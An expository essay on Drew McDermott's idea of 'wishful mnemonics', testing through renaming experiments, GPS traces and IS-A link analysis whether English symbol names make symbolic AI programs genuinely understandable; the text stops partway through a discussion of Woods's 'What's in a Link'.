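# Wishful mnemonics: whether readable symbol names make an AI program understandable

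## Why English names make a program look understandable

A wishful mnemonic is a name for part of a computer program that describes what the programmer hopes the part does, when nobody has shown that it does. (In programming, a mnemonic is a name that is easy to remember.) The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), a short and fairly bad-tempered attack on his own field, artificial intelligence. He complained that researchers called pieces of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then credited the programs with everything those words mean to a person.

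People still claim that some kinds of AI program are transparent because their parts are readable. They usually contrast these programs with neural networks, which learn huge numbers of numerical parameters from data and whose decision-making can be quite opaque, as Mitchell (2021) observes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Programmers write the facts and rules of a symbolic program using discrete items with English names, so a reader can open the file and find items named after goals, plans and beliefs. Designs that copy the stages of human reasoning get similar credit, as do newer programs that call a language model repeatedly and store the results in slots with names like PLAN and MEMORY. In each case, the argument is that because a person can read the program, it is legible, meaning that a person can correctly tell what it is doing and why. McDermott's complaint puts that inference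 in doubt, because the reader's understanding may come from their own knowledge of English.

The paper appeared in the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, and the philosopher John Haugeland reprinted it in his 1981 anthology *Mind Design*. Wishful mnemonics are one of three bad habits that McDermott ridicules. The other two, according to a summary the programmer Ireson-Paine wrote 33 years later in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, are expecting a program's modules to work well together once they can exchange messages in natural language, and treating a list of the faults in version one as if it were version two. McDermott admitted to all three. The paper has no experiments, so his account of how names affect readers is a practitioner's observation that needs testing.

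### What a symbol is to the computer

A symbol is a discrete item in a program, such as GOAL, that the program can store, move and compare with other items. In Lisp, the language of much early AI work, a symbol is a small record in memory, and its name is a string of characters attached to that record. A Lisp program checks whether two items are the same symbol by checking whether they are the same record, without comparing the letters in their names.

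A longer name can take up more memory. According to maclisp.info's *The Revised Maclisp Manual*, which documents one dialect of Lisp, a bare symbol uses five words of memory (a word is the machine's basic unit of storage) if its name has five characters or fewer, plus two words for each further five characters or part of five. UNDERSTAND has ten letters, so it uses seven words. G0034, the sort of meaningless name that Lisp generates on request (called a gensym), uses five. Apart from what appears on the screen when the program prints the name, those two extra words are about the only difference the English makes to the machine.

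Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, held that a symbol gives a program access to a structure stored somewhere else. *What's in a name*, an essay on the programming blog of the trading firm Jane Street, compares this with a web address, which is short but lets a browser fetch a large page from the other side of the planet. Newell thought people work in the same way. What someone knows about Neil Armstrong is stored in one part of the head, and a much smaller structure elsewhere gives access to it. On this view, a symbol is only as useful as the structure it leads to, and a symbol that leads to nothing is empty whatever its name.

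Programmers have two common ways of giving symbols something to lead to. One is the production rule, an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match the symbols in memory. Here is an invented example:

```
IF    (GOAL DRINK) and (HOLDING CUP) and (EMPTY CUP)
THEN  add (GOAL FILL CUP) to memory
```

The program looks through its rules for one whose conditions all match what is in memory, carries out its THEN part, and looks again. This rule fires because the symbol GOAL in its condition is the same record as the symbol GOAL in memory, and the other symbols match in the same way. A person who reads the rule also knows that drinking relieves thirst and that an empty cup is no use to a thirsty person, but neither fact is in the program.

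This gap caused serious problems for the expert systems of the 1980s, commercial programs in which people wrote down a specialist's knowledge as rules. Mitchell recounts that these systems were brittle, often failing in new situations, because the specialists relied on common sense that the rules left out. Readable names probably helped to hide the omission. A specialist who proofreads a rule in English supplies the missing common sense without noticing, so the rule looks complete.

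The other common structure is the semantic network, a set of symbols (nodes) with labelled links between them. The design draws on the psychological theory that human memory consists of concepts joined by associations. In McDermott's example, a link labelled IS-A joins the node HAPPINESS to the node STATE-OF-MIND. This appears to record that happiness is a state of mind. But the HAPPINESS node has nothing inside it. In *Truly Part Of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, quotes McDermott's description of it as "a naked LISP token with a suggestive English name". The program can follow the link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND, but anything more depends on what other code does with IS-A.

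The founders of symbolic AI had a serious reason for thinking that such structures could amount to thought. Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, that a system that manipulates symbols, such as a digital computer, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. The award citation at the head of Newell and Simon (1976) credits them with the idea that human cognition can be described as a symbol system, and with programs that simulate human problem solving. Accepting all this doesn't entitle a programmer to call a symbol GOAL, though it might seem to. The hypothesis implies that some arrangement of symbols is enough for intelligence, but not that the one a programmer has called UNDERSTAND is.

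### Why purpose names work in ordinary programs

McDermott called naming things by purpose liberating in ordinary programming. He pointed out that the structured programming movement of his day wanted programmers to write a whole program in terms of purposes before choosing how to carry out each one.

The name SORT is short for a definition people agreed on before anyone wrote the routine, which is that the same items come out in order. Anyone who doubts that the name fits can test the routine on a list. The name still fits if another programmer swaps in a faster method. A reader of a long program can learn from the name what the routine achieves without having to read the details.

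There is no agreed definition of understanding for the name UNDERSTAND to abbreviate. McDermott argued that a researcher who sets out to write an understanding program hopes to come closer to writing the first implementation, rather than having found a better way to do a well-understood job. If he names the program's main loop UNDERSTAND, he assumes the answer to a question his research should settle, which is whether the loop does any understanding. In the passage that Mitchell quotes, McDermott says that such a researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and that the person he misleads most may be himself.

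The argument depends on whether there is a test of the name that people accept independently of the program, and this applies to AI and other software alike. An AI program can contain a well-named SORT routine. Even GOAL can be harmless if the programmer defines it as "the description of the desired result that the user types in" and nobody takes it to mean more, but readers do. McDermott wrote that a programmer who uses the word can feel enormous power at their fingertips, and that the feeling is an illusion.

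### McDermott's cases

His best-known case is the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which Newell and Simon developed in 1957. The user gives GPS a starting situation, a desired result and a set of permitted moves. The program compares the current situation with the desired one, picks a move that removes some difference, and repeats. If the move isn't yet possible, making it possible becomes a new subgoal. Expectations were high, and O'Reilly's *GPS*, a chapter of Peter Norvig's AI programming textbook, quotes Simon as announcing that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create".

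McDermott thought that the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement. According to *General Problem Solver*, a page on the programmers' wiki C2 Wiki, he would have preferred "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". That is a fair description, because the program searches a network of possible situations linked by moves, and it chooses each step using a local feature, the difference between the current situation and the goal.

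Newell and Simon had some basis for calling GPS "general". According to the account at Atari Archives, its important design feature is that it separates the description of a particular problem from the reasoning method, so a user can apply one mechanism to many different tasks. This kind of generality is useful, but it is much less than the ability to solve problems in general, which is how most people would read the name. Norvig lists many reasons why GPS is less general than it first appears, including the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with three blocks. Block C sits on block A, with B beside them, and the task is to get A onto B and B onto C. A program that finishes either subgoal first must undo it to reach the other. A small child who sees the whole stack at once moves C out of the way, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

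McDermott also criticised his own work. He and Gerald Sussman had designed the AI programming language Conniver and written its manual, McDermott and Sussman (1974). Conniver let a program keep several databases of facts at once, so that it could try out an assumption in one without disturbing another. They called these databases "contexts". McDermott decided that this was dumb, because the name suggested that understanding a sentence in context would be easy in Conniver, when the language only provided more than one database. "Context" is a subtler case than GPS because the word is hardly boastful, but it does harm because it is also the name of a hard unsolved problem in a neighbouring field.

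McDermott's last case is mechanical translation. He joked that if researchers had called it "word-by-word text manipulation", they might still be getting government grants. According to Lehmann (1978), a public demonstration in 1954 attracted sponsors, and grants and contracts reached 20 million dollars by 1964, but no system produced translations that people could use without considerable editing. The sponsors asked for a review, and the committee's 1966 report, known as ALPAC, was highly critical and recommended against further support, favouring linguistics research and aids for human translators. However, it is hard to imagine sponsors giving 20 million dollars for word-by-word text manipulation in the first place. The name "mechanical translation" probably helped to attract the money, and it also set the standard by which the committee judged the systems inadequate.

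By the time McDermott wrote, the wishful word "understanding" had become part of the ordinary name of a research area. Wilks (1976) surveyed the area's main projects that same year in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*. A wishful name is less objectionable for a research area than for a program's main loop, because readers can take it as the researchers' goal. Even so, Haugeland (1981) warned readers in *Semantic engines* that "AI" has a more specific meaning than the words suggest.

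Mitchell argues that this kind of language can mislead even when specialists mean it as shorthand. In her recent examples, IBM's website claimed that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages", and the lead researcher on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, described the moment when it "thought it would win". She grants that the scientists know their programs don't understand or think as people do, but says that journalists and the public don't know it, and that the words can also unconsciously shape how experts picture their own systems. Her claim about journalists and the public is easy to believe, given the headlines she collects about computers that beat people at "reading". Her claim about experts repeats McDermott's, and she supports it with examples of how experts talk, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of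 what they believe.

### His two remedies

McDermott proposed that a researcher give the program's main loop a meaningless name, such as G0034, and then see whether he can convince himself or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding. Any evidence that persuades them then has to come from what the loop does.

A researcher can instead name a part of a program for its intrinsic properties, as in McDermott's example, NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. Such a program takes two nodes in a semantic network, follows the links from each, and reports where the paths meet. Given HAPPINESS and ANGER, it might report STATE-OF-MIND. Some researchers may sincerely believe that understanding consists of finding such intersections. That is a substantive theory and could be right, but naming the program UNDERSTAND hides it, because the program then seems to understand by definition. A researcher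 who uses the plainer name has to state the theory separately, so others can dispute it.

Names like G0034 are useful for testing, but they make a large program very hard to maintain because nobody can find their way around it. A team could work with the descriptive name. It is still English and can still be wrong, but a programmer can give the routine two nodes and check whether the result matches the name, just as they could test a routine called SORT.

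### What a reader may think the names deliver

Someone who sees readable names in a program may think they know how it runs, what its symbols refer to, and whether it has the ability the names suggest. Knowing any one of these does not mean knowing the others.

The rules determine how the program runs. Suppose the rule about the cup belongs to a program with no rule that ever deletes (GOAL DRINK). A reader who goes by the English will expect the program to stop trying to drink once it has drunk, but it won't. Someone reading the same rules in meaningless symbols would find them tedious to follow, but wouldn't be misled in this way.

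Reference is the relation between a symbol and the thing or class of things in the world that it stands for. In a payroll program, the symbol EMPLOYEE-0412 refers to a particular woman in accounts because clerks update her record when her salary or address changes. The symbol CUP in the invented rule has no such connection to cups. A person could trace every step of the program containing that rule and still have only the spelling as evidence that it is about cups.

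Knowing how a program works and what its symbols refer to reveals little about its ability. A reader can follow GPS's search move by move and know exactly which wooden block each symbol stands for, and the program will still fail on a problem with three blocks. The name "General Problem Solver" is a claim about performance across problems, so only that performance can support it.

The checks below test these separately. Some examine the running program, others examine how its symbols connect to the world or whether it has the ability a label names, and one tests whether English names mislead human readers. The easiest check is McDermott's own, which is to remove the names.

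## Replacing every name with a meaningless one

The renaming test replaces every readable name in a program with a gensym, to find out what changes for the program and for the person reading it. For a small symbolic program it takes a few minutes:

1. List every name the programmer chose, including the names of variables. Leave out words such as IF and THEN, because the programming language defines what those do.
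2. Give each name a different gensym, in random order so that the numbers give nothing away.
3. Swap the gensyms in everywhere, including in the data, and delete the comments.
4. Run both versions on the same input and compare them step by step.
5. Give the new version to someone who has never seen the old one, and ask them what it does and what it is about.

The programmer can do all of this alone except the last step, since nobody can unlearn that G44 used to be HARMFUL.

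### A three-rule program

The invented program below picks actions that achieve a goal and rejects the harmful ones. HARMFUL(BURN-CHAIRS) records that burning the chairs is harmful. The lowercase letters are variables, so *a* can match any symbol, but it has to match the same one throughout a rule.

```
1.  IF GOAL(g) and ACHIEVES(a,g)        THEN CANDIDATE(a)
2.  IF CANDIDATE(a) and HARMFUL(a)      THEN BLOCKED(a)
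3.  IF CANDIDATE(a) and not BLOCKED(a)  THEN DO(a)

GOAL(WARM-ROOM)
ACHIEVES(LIGHT-STOVE, WARM-ROOM)
ACHIEVES(BURN-CHAIRS, WARM-ROOM)
ACHIEVES(OPEN-WINDOW, COOL-ROOM)
HARMFUL(BURN-CHAIRS)
```

The interpreter, the software that runs the rules, starts at rule 1 and works down until it finds a rule whose conditions match the facts in memory and whose conclusion is new. It adds that conclusion to memory and goes back to rule 1, stopping when no rule can add anything. Within a rule, it tries the facts in the order they entered memory. The condition "not BLOCKED(a)" holds if BLOCKED(a) is not in memory at that moment.

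Here is the same program after renaming:

```
1.  IF G31(y) and G08(x,y)      THEN G19(x)
2.  IF G19(x) and G44(x)        THEN G27(x)
3.  IF G19(x) and not G27(x)    THEN G12(x)

G31(G50)
G08(G15, G50)
G08(G36, G50)
G08(G22, G03)
G44(G36)
```

Both versions take four steps and stop:

| Step | Rule | Added to memory, in English | Added to memory, in gensyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | CANDIDATE(LIGHT-STOVE) | G19(G15) |
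| 2 | 1 | CANDIDATE(BURN-CHAIRS) | G19(G36) |
| 3 | 2 | BLOCKED(BURN-CHAIRS) | G27(G36) |
| 4 | 3 | DO(LIGHT-STOVE) | G12(G15) |

In step 1, the interpreter matches GOAL(g) with GOAL(WARM-ROOM), so *g* stands for WARM-ROOM. It then looks for an ACHIEVES fact with WARM-ROOM in second place and finds the one about the stove. Opening the window is not a candidate, because COOL-ROOM and WARM-ROOM are different symbols. In the renamed version, the corresponding action, G22, is not a candidate because G03 and G50 are different symbols.

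### Why the two runs must match

Any program for this interpreter would behave the same way after renaming, and the proof is short. Write *r* for the renaming, so that r(HARMFUL) is G44. The renaming is one-to-one, meaning that different symbols always get different gensyms. So for any two symbols *s* and *t*:

s = t exactly when r(s) = r(t)

Suppose that at some point the renamed program's memory holds the renamed versions of the original program's facts, in the same order. This is true at the start, because that is how the tester made the data. To match a condition with a fact, the interpreter goes through the positions one at a time, and there are three cases:

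- The condition has a symbol there. The interpreter checks whether the fact has the same symbol, and by the line above it gets the same answer in both programs.
- The condition has a variable that hasn't matched anything yet. The variable takes on whatever symbol is there, *t* in the original and r(t) in the renamed version.
- The condition has a variable that has already matched something. The interpreter checks whether the old symbol and the new one are equal, and again it gets the same answer in both.

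So the same rule matches the same facts in both programs. A "not" condition holds when a search finds nothing, so it holds in both programs or in neither. The check for whether a conclusion is new compares symbols in the same way. The interpreter therefore adds the renamed version of the original conclusion to the renamed program's memory. The two memories still correspond, and the same argument applies to the next step.

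The proof fails if the renaming isn't one-to-one. If someone replaces both CANDIDATE and HARMFUL with G19, rule 2 blocks every candidate and the room stays cold.

The gensym version can therefore do whatever the English version can do by running its rules. Anyone who believes that the English version recognises harm has to believe the same of the version that contains G44. *An Overview of OWL, A Language for Knowledge Representation* openly describes symbols as strings of characters that stand for senses of English words and have "no innate significance". OWL represents meanings with a separate type of data, the concept. But a program also stores concepts, compares them and links them to one another, so the proof covers the labels on concepts as well.

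### Where spelling does affect the program

The proof assumes that a program only compares, stores and moves its symbols. Some code does more than that.

Renaming can change what a program does if the program sorts by name. If the interpreter tried actions in alphabetical order, it would reach BURN-CHAIRS before LIGHT-STOVE in the English version, but G15 (the stove) before G36 (the chairs) in the gensym version, so steps 1 and 2 would swap. The swap makes no difference here because the program considers both actions anyway, but a program that stopped at the first permitted action might behave differently after renaming. Programmers can introduce this dependence on names by accident, since some languages store items in an order that depends on their spelling.

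Other code depends on the spelling of names by design. In Fortran, an old language for scientific computing, a variable whose name begins with any letter from I to N holds whole numbers unless the programmer declares otherwise. If a variable called RATE holds a tax rate of 0.05 and is renamed LEVY, Fortran drops the fraction and the tax becomes zero.

Names also matter in the program's input and output. If a user types HARMFUL into the renamed program, the word will match nothing unless someone also translates the input. Someone who reads DO(LIGHT-STOVE) on the screen may light the stove, but someone who reads G12(G15) won't. If the person who lit the stove then types in the result, the English name has affected the program's next run.

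Many recent programs also pass their names to a language model, which learned from English text and may well respond differently to GOAL than to G31. No proof like the one above covers these programs, so the effect of renaming has to be tested by experiment.

### What a reader can still work out

A patient reader of the gensym version can work out much of what the program does. Anything in the class G44 that reaches G19 ends up in G27, and rule 3 skips everything in G27, so being in G44 excludes an item in G19 from rule 3. No rule adds anything to G44, so its members must come from whoever wrote the data. The reader can also predict that deleting G44(G36) and rerunning the program will produce G12(G36) as well as G12(G15).

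The reader can even spot a weakness that the English tends to hide. If a programmer moves rule 3 to the top of the list, the interpreter reaches it before rule 2 can block anything, so it adds G12(G36) to memory before G27(G36). In English, the program gives the order to burn the chairs and then blocks it. Someone who sees the word BLOCKED may assume that a blocked action can't happen, instead of checking the rules as they would have to with G27.

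The reader can't tell that the vetoed items are harmful, or that the rules concern heating. The same three rules could produce a list of job interviews, with G31 standing for open vacancies, G08 for "is qualified for" and G44 for applicants who have withdrawn.

In a 1997 essay, which the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes at length, the AI researcher Philip Agre described what goes missing when names are replaced. He wrote that in practice AI researchers try to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", that is, words like planning and choosing. He didn't think they were consciously deceiving anyone, but he argued that the vagueness of the words makes a method seem widely applicable, even when each application forces the designer to make wildly unreasonable assumptions, often without noticing.

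The three-rule program makes an assumption of this kind. Anyone can narrate it in English as a program that wants a warm room but won't do harm to get one. Now add the fact ACHIEVES(BURN-BOOKS, WARM-ROOM). Burning the books becomes a candidate, nothing vetoes it, and the program adds DO(BURN-BOOKS). This will surprise someone who has taken HARMFUL to mean what it means in English. Nobody reading the gensym version would be surprised, because the new item isn't in G44. The unreasonable assumption is that somebody has listed every harmful action in advance. (Whether the actions already on the list really are harmful is a separate matter.)

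### Names that don't grow back

McDermott's version of the test replaces only some of the names. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Truly Part Of You*, McDermott advised the disciplined programmer to "try using gensyms in key places and see if he still admires his system". If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the network records only that HAPPINESS IS-A G1073, which McDermott thought looked much more dubious than saying that happiness is a state of mind. Ireson-Paine, summarizing him in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, notes that he spent three pages on the abuse of IS-A alone.

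Replacing only the key names is a good way to find out how much one word contributes to a reader's confidence, but the remaining English still gives hints. If we replace only HARMFUL, rule 2 becomes "if CANDIDATE(a) and G44(a) then BLOCKED(a)", and most people would guess that G44 is some sort of objection to the action.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay takes the test further by replacing every name, which turns the fact about happiness into G1071(G1072,G1073). He points out that nobody could tell whether this was about hamburgers, apples or happiness, and that the English names "don't grow back" once someone deletes them.

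A reader who commented on *Truly Part Of You* objected that a real program would use each symbol in many facts, not just one. If it also stored the facts that waves produce interference patterns and that light does, it could recover a lost fact that light is waves. This seems right, though the inference is a guess, because two things can share a property without one being a kind of the other. A program could have a rule for making such guesses, and by the proof above the rule would work just as well in gensyms. But it would restore only the missing fact, not the words "light" and "waves". A human reader with enough facts might guess the words, and people do attempt this sort of decoding for fun. Another commenter mentions the Contact Project, whose participants try to interpret a message that is entirely in gensyms. The three-rule program has only five facts, so a reader would have very little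 evidence for guessing its words.

Yudkowsky then applies the idea to people. Someone who hears from a physicist that light is waves can answer "Waves!" when asked what light is made of. But the listener might have had the same expectations about what would happen if the physicist had said that light was made of little curvy things. So Yudkowsky suggests asking of any belief, "Could I regenerate this knowledge if it were somehow deleted from my mind?" He thinks he could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if he forgot every proof of it, but is less sure that he would think of the theorem if he had forgotten that too. Knowledge that someone could rebuild this way is, in the words of his title, truly part of them.

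Yudkowsky says his test is similar in spirit to renaming, but it removes a fact instead of the labels and checks whether anything can restore it. In the three-rule program, if CANDIDATE(BURN-CHAIRS) is deleted from memory, rule 1 puts it back, and rule 2 does the same for BLOCKED(BURN-CHAIRS). If HARMFUL(BURN-CHAIRS) is deleted, a person has to type it in again, because the program cannot work out what is harmful.

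### The calculators that only remember

Yudkowsky had posted a parable about the same problem, *Artificial Addition*, the day before. In it, people can add by instinct but do not know how they do it. Their pocket calculators look up sums in a large table that experts typed in by hand, covering numbers from zero to one hundred. The calculators are useful, but entering two hundred plus two hundred gives "Error: Outrange".

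Some philosophers in this world say that the Lisp symbol for thirty-seven needs no internal structure, because it gets its meaning from referring to thirty-seven sheep and from its relations to other numbers. The renaming test shows how the calculator uses such a symbol. One entry in its table is Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen. If the three numbers are renamed G2, G5 and G9, the calculator still looks up G2 and G5 and returns G9, and someone still has to translate the answer. If the entry is deleted, nothing else in the calculator can replace it.

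A real computer doesn't store sums. As Yudkowsky notes, it can add large numbers because each number has a structure, an ordered row of 32 bits. To add seven (0111) and six (0110), looking at just the last four bits, it works from right to left:

- 1 + 0 gives 1.
- 1 + 1 gives 0, carry 1.
- 1 + 1 plus the carried 1 gives 1, carry 1.
- 0 + 0 plus the carried 1 gives 1.

The result is 1101, or thirteen, and the same procedure adds two hundred to two hundred without anyone having entered the answer. Here the spelling of a number does matter. If someone replaced the whole of 0111 with the gensym G2, the procedure would have no bits to work on. Depending on the spelling is a good sign in this case, because the spelling contains the information the computer needs to add.

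Arithmetic suits the parable unusually well because a short procedure generates every sum, whereas nobody has a comparable procedure for generating every harmful action. Yudkowsky has one character propose training neural networks to do arithmetic without anyone understanding how they do it. He means this as another way of avoiding the problem, but people have since trained networks that do arithmetic, and their makers only partly understand how. The parable is therefore a poor guide to what machines can achieve without their designers' insight. It is more useful for showing that a fact stored under an English name gives a program that one fact but no way to produce others like it.

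Some knowledge can't pass the regeneration test and doesn't need to. As one commenter on *Truly Part Of You* pointed out, people can't derive the word for "desk" in a foreign language and have to look it up.

### Payroll software fails the test too

An obvious objection is that the renaming test proves too much. Here is a rule from an imaginary payroll program, before and after:

```
IF HOURS(e,h) and RATE(e,r)  THEN  PAY(e, h × r)
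IF G02(x,y) and G71(x,z)     THEN  G58(x, y × z)
```

A reader of the second line can tell that the program multiplies two numbers that belong to the same item, but not whether it is working out wages or the area of carpets. The names can't be recovered here either, just as an employee's hourly rate couldn't be if somebody deleted it. Yet nobody thinks that PAY is a wishful mnemonic. If ordinary software fails the test, it is hard to see why failing should count against an AI program.

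Every program loses the meaning of its names when they are replaced, so that loss isn't evidence that a name is wrong. Support for a name has to come from elsewhere. PAY, like SORT, has that support because it is short for a specification that people agreed on separately. Under the employment contract, a woman who works 38 hours at £15 an hour should get £570 before tax, and a program that calculates a different amount is wrong.

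The name HARMFUL would have the same support if a household agreed that it meant "on the list taped to the fridge". But a salesman who tells the household that the program avoids harm means harm in the ordinary sense, which no list can fully define.

The same thing can go wrong in payroll. Suppose the program sets bonuses from a field called MERIT. The company has no agreed definition of merit, so managers may take the word at face value when they defend a bonus. The field may contain a supervisor's considered rating or the number of hours each employee stayed logged in, and the only way to find out is to read the code that fills it.

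## Reading the code that uses each name

Renaming a symbol shows that its spelling doesn't affect what the program does. To find out what the symbol does, the tester ignores the word, finds every piece of code that creates, reads, compares or deletes the symbol, and lists what the program can conclude or do because the symbol is there. This list is the symbol's inferential role. The tester can then see how much of the word's English meaning the list covers. GOAL and IS-A, two of the names McDermott complained about, are good ones to start with because the code behind them is short and people have argued about them at length.

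### What counts as a goal in GPS

The textbook chapter on the General Problem Solver comes with a working program. Norvig (1991), in *gps1.lisp*, rebuilt GPS in less than a page of Lisp. His program keeps a list of the conditions that hold at the moment, which he calls the state. The user also supplies operators, which describe the permitted moves. Each operator has an action, the preconditions it needs, an add list of conditions it brings about, and a delete list of conditions it ends. The program works like this:

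1. GPS takes the user's goals in order and passes each one to a routine called ACHIEVE.
2. ACHIEVE looks for the goal in the state. If the goal is there, ACHIEVE reports success and does nothing more.
3. If the goal isn't there, ACHIEVE finds the operators that have it on their add lists and tries them until one works.
4. To try an operator, the program passes each of its preconditions to ACHIEVE. If they all succeed, it prints EXECUTING and the name of the action, takes the delete list out of the state and puts the add list in.
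5. If ACHIEVE reports success for every one of the user's goals, GPS returns the word SOLVED.

The textbook's main example is about a parent who has to get a son to school when the car has a dead battery. Kjellerstrand, in *GPS School problem in Picat*, lists the full plan, which has six steps because the parent must first look up the repair shop's number, telephone, and explain the problem. A shortened version needs only three operators:

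| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIVE-SHOP-MONEY | HAVE-MONEY | SHOP-HAS-MONEY | HAVE-MONEY |
| SHOP-INSTALLS-BATTERY | SHOP-HAS-MONEY | CAR-WORKS | nothing |
| DRIVE-SON-TO-SCHOOL | SON-AT-HOME, CAR-WORKS | SON-AT-SCHOOL | SON-AT-HOME |

Suppose the state is SON-AT-HOME and HAVE-MONEY, and the user types two goals, HAVE-MONEY and SON-AT-SCHOOL. The parent wants the boy at school and also wants to keep the money. Here is what the program does:

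| Step | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for HAVE-MONEY and finds it | SON-AT-HOME, HAVE-MONEY |
| 2 | Looks for SON-AT-SCHOOL, doesn't find it, and tries DRIVE-SON-TO-SCHOOL | the same |
| 3 | Finds SON-AT-HOME but not CAR-WORKS, and tries SHOP-INSTALLS-BATTERY | the same |
| 4 | Doesn't find SHOP-HAS-MONEY, and tries GIVE-SHOP-MONEY | the same |
| 5 | Finds HAVE-MONEY and applies GIVE-SHOP-MONEY | SON-AT-HOME, SHOP-HAS-MONEY |
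| 6 | Applies SHOP-INSTALLS-BATTERY | SON-AT-HOME, SHOP-HAS-MONEY, CAR-WORKS |
| 7 | Applies DRIVE-SON-TO-SCHOOL | SHOP-HAS-MONEY, CAR-WORKS, SON-AT-SCHOOL |
| 8 | Returns SOLVED | the same |

The money is gone, but the program reports that it has solved the problem. If the user types the same two goals in the other order, the program makes the same three moves and then looks for HAVE-MONEY, which is no longer there. No operator adds it, so the program returns NIL, Lisp's value for false. Both runs end in the same state, but the program reports success only in the first.

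All the code that touches a goal is in the five steps above, so the goal's inferential role is easy to write down. The program checks whether the goal is in the state and, if it is missing, applies an operator that adds it. This covers part of the everyday idea, in which a goal determines which means are chosen and leads to subgoals, as when a parent who needs the car and finds the battery dead thinks of the repair shop.

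Someone who wants to keep their money still wants to keep it while they work on something else, and notices that paying the shop will use it up. The short program would have saved the money if it had done the same, but after step 1 none of its code reads HAVE-MONEY as one of the user's goals.

SOLVED is a wishful mnemonic too. It records only that each goal was in the state at some moment, and the goals may not all be there at the end. EXECUTING is worse in one respect, because the program prints it before it has found a complete plan. With the goals in the second order, a parent who follows the messages as they appear will have paid for the battery before the program gives up.

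Norvig (1991), in *gps.lisp*, fixed these faults in his final version. It checks that every goal still holds after it has dealt with the last one, returns the moves together at the end, and tries the goals in the user's order and then in reverse. On the shortened school problem it correctly returns NIL for both orders, since no sequence of those three moves leaves the boy at school and the money in the parent's pocket. It also keeps a list of the goals it is working on and abandons a line of search that leads back to one of them. The short version has no such list, so if the only way to learn the shop's number were to ring the shop and ask, it would loop until it ran out of memory.

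The final version is closer to the everyday idea of a goal, but with three goals it tries only two of the six possible orders, so it can miss a plan that another order would find. Both files use the name GOAL, so a reader can't tell from the name which version they are looking at.

The goals in the original GPS were more elaborate than either. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a goal as a structure that took up 100 to 150 words of memory. Each goal had one of three types: transform one object into another, apply an operator, or reduce a difference. The program kept its goals in a network, recorded its attempts at each one, and moved to the goal above or to a new subgoal depending on how an attempt went.

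The code of the original GPS had hardly any English in it. Newell wrote it in the language IPL-V, with symbols like G1 and K70, and stored the name of the current goal in a cell called Y2. These symbols are practically gensyms, and the guide explains them in two long appendices. The English was in the documentation, where Newell wrote that goals "describe the situations GPS wishes to obtain". He acknowledged that the program's title was partly an aspiration. So a wishful name can affect a reader even if it appears only in the documentation, and a tester should also check the words in the manual against the code.

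### One link with four jobs

GOAL has one role in each program, even if it is a thin one. IS-A is harder, because people used the same link for several relations that support different conclusions. Here are four of them:

| Link | What the author means | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| CLYDE IS-A ELEPHANT | Clyde is a member of the class of elephants | Whatever is true of every elephant is true of Clyde |
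| ELEPHANT IS-A MAMMAL | Elephants are a subclass of mammals | Whatever is true of every mammal is true of every elephant |
| ELEPHANT IS-A GRAY-THING | Elephants are typically gray | Clyde is probably gray |
| TRIANGLE IS-A THREE-SIDED-POLYGON | This is the definition of a triangle | Every triangle has three sides, and every three-sided polygon is a triangle |

Suppose that a program has just one rule for the link:

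```
IF IS-A(x,y) and IS-A(y,z)  THEN  IS-A(x,z)
```

From the first two links it concludes that Clyde is a mammal, which is right. From the first and third it concludes that Clyde is gray, without the "probably". If someone adds the perfectly reasonable fact ELEPHANT IS-A SPECIES, the program concludes that Clyde is a species. In the notation of set theory, with *c* for Clyde, *E* for the elephants, *M* for the mammals and *S* for the set of species:

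c ∈ E and E ⊆ M together imply c ∈ M

c ∈ E and E ∈ S together do not imply c ∈ S

The symbol ∈ means "is a member of" and ⊆ means "is a subclass of". Only ⊆ can be chained in this way, but the program can't distinguish the two because both appear in its memory as IS-A. The triangle link also conveys less to the program than its author meant. The link only goes one way, so if the program learns that some shape is a three-sided polygon, the rule doesn't let it conclude that the shape is a triangle.

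Teaching materials show how easily people switch between these meanings. In *TEACH SEMNET1*, a computer file for students, Khabaza (1985) explains a link from BIRD to ANIMAL as recording that a bird is a kind of animal. In the next sentence, he says such links represent that one concept is an instance of another. His rule for using them is that if an A is a kind of B, and a B has some property, then an A has it too. His examples are sensible, such as that canaries have hearts because animals do. The rule works on both readings if the property belongs to each individual animal, but fails if it belongs to the class as a whole. For example, birds are numerous and a canary is a bird, but an individual canary is not numerous.

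With Khabaza's rule, the link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND in McDermott's example lets HAPPINESS inherit whatever the program stores about states of mind. If the network contains the fact that states of mind end, the program can conclude that happiness ends. If it contains no facts about states of mind, the program can conclude nothing from the link. A tester can therefore judge how much the link contributes by counting the facts stored about states of mind.

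Ireson-Paine, writing in Dr. Dobb's, recommends McDermott's pages on IS-A to anyone who models the world using inheritance. In many programming languages, a class of objects can inherit routines from another class, and programmers often justify this by saying that one thing "is a" kind of the other. Every square is a rectangle, so a programmer might let the class SQUARE inherit from RECTANGLE. But if RECTANGLE has a routine that changes the width and not the height, SQUARE inherits it too, and using it produces a square with unequal sides. The English sentence is true, but in the code IS-A means "has every routine of", and a square shouldn't have a routine that changes only its width.

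### What Woods asked of a link

In *What's in a Link* (1975), William Woods made a more general version of this complaint a year before McDermott's paper. His example is a node with two links. One, labelled SUPERC (for "superconcept"), points to TELEPHONE, and the other, labelled MOD (for "modifier"), points to BLACK. Woods asks whether the node stands for the concept of a black telephone or asserts that telephones are black, and in the second case, whether it means all telephones or only some.

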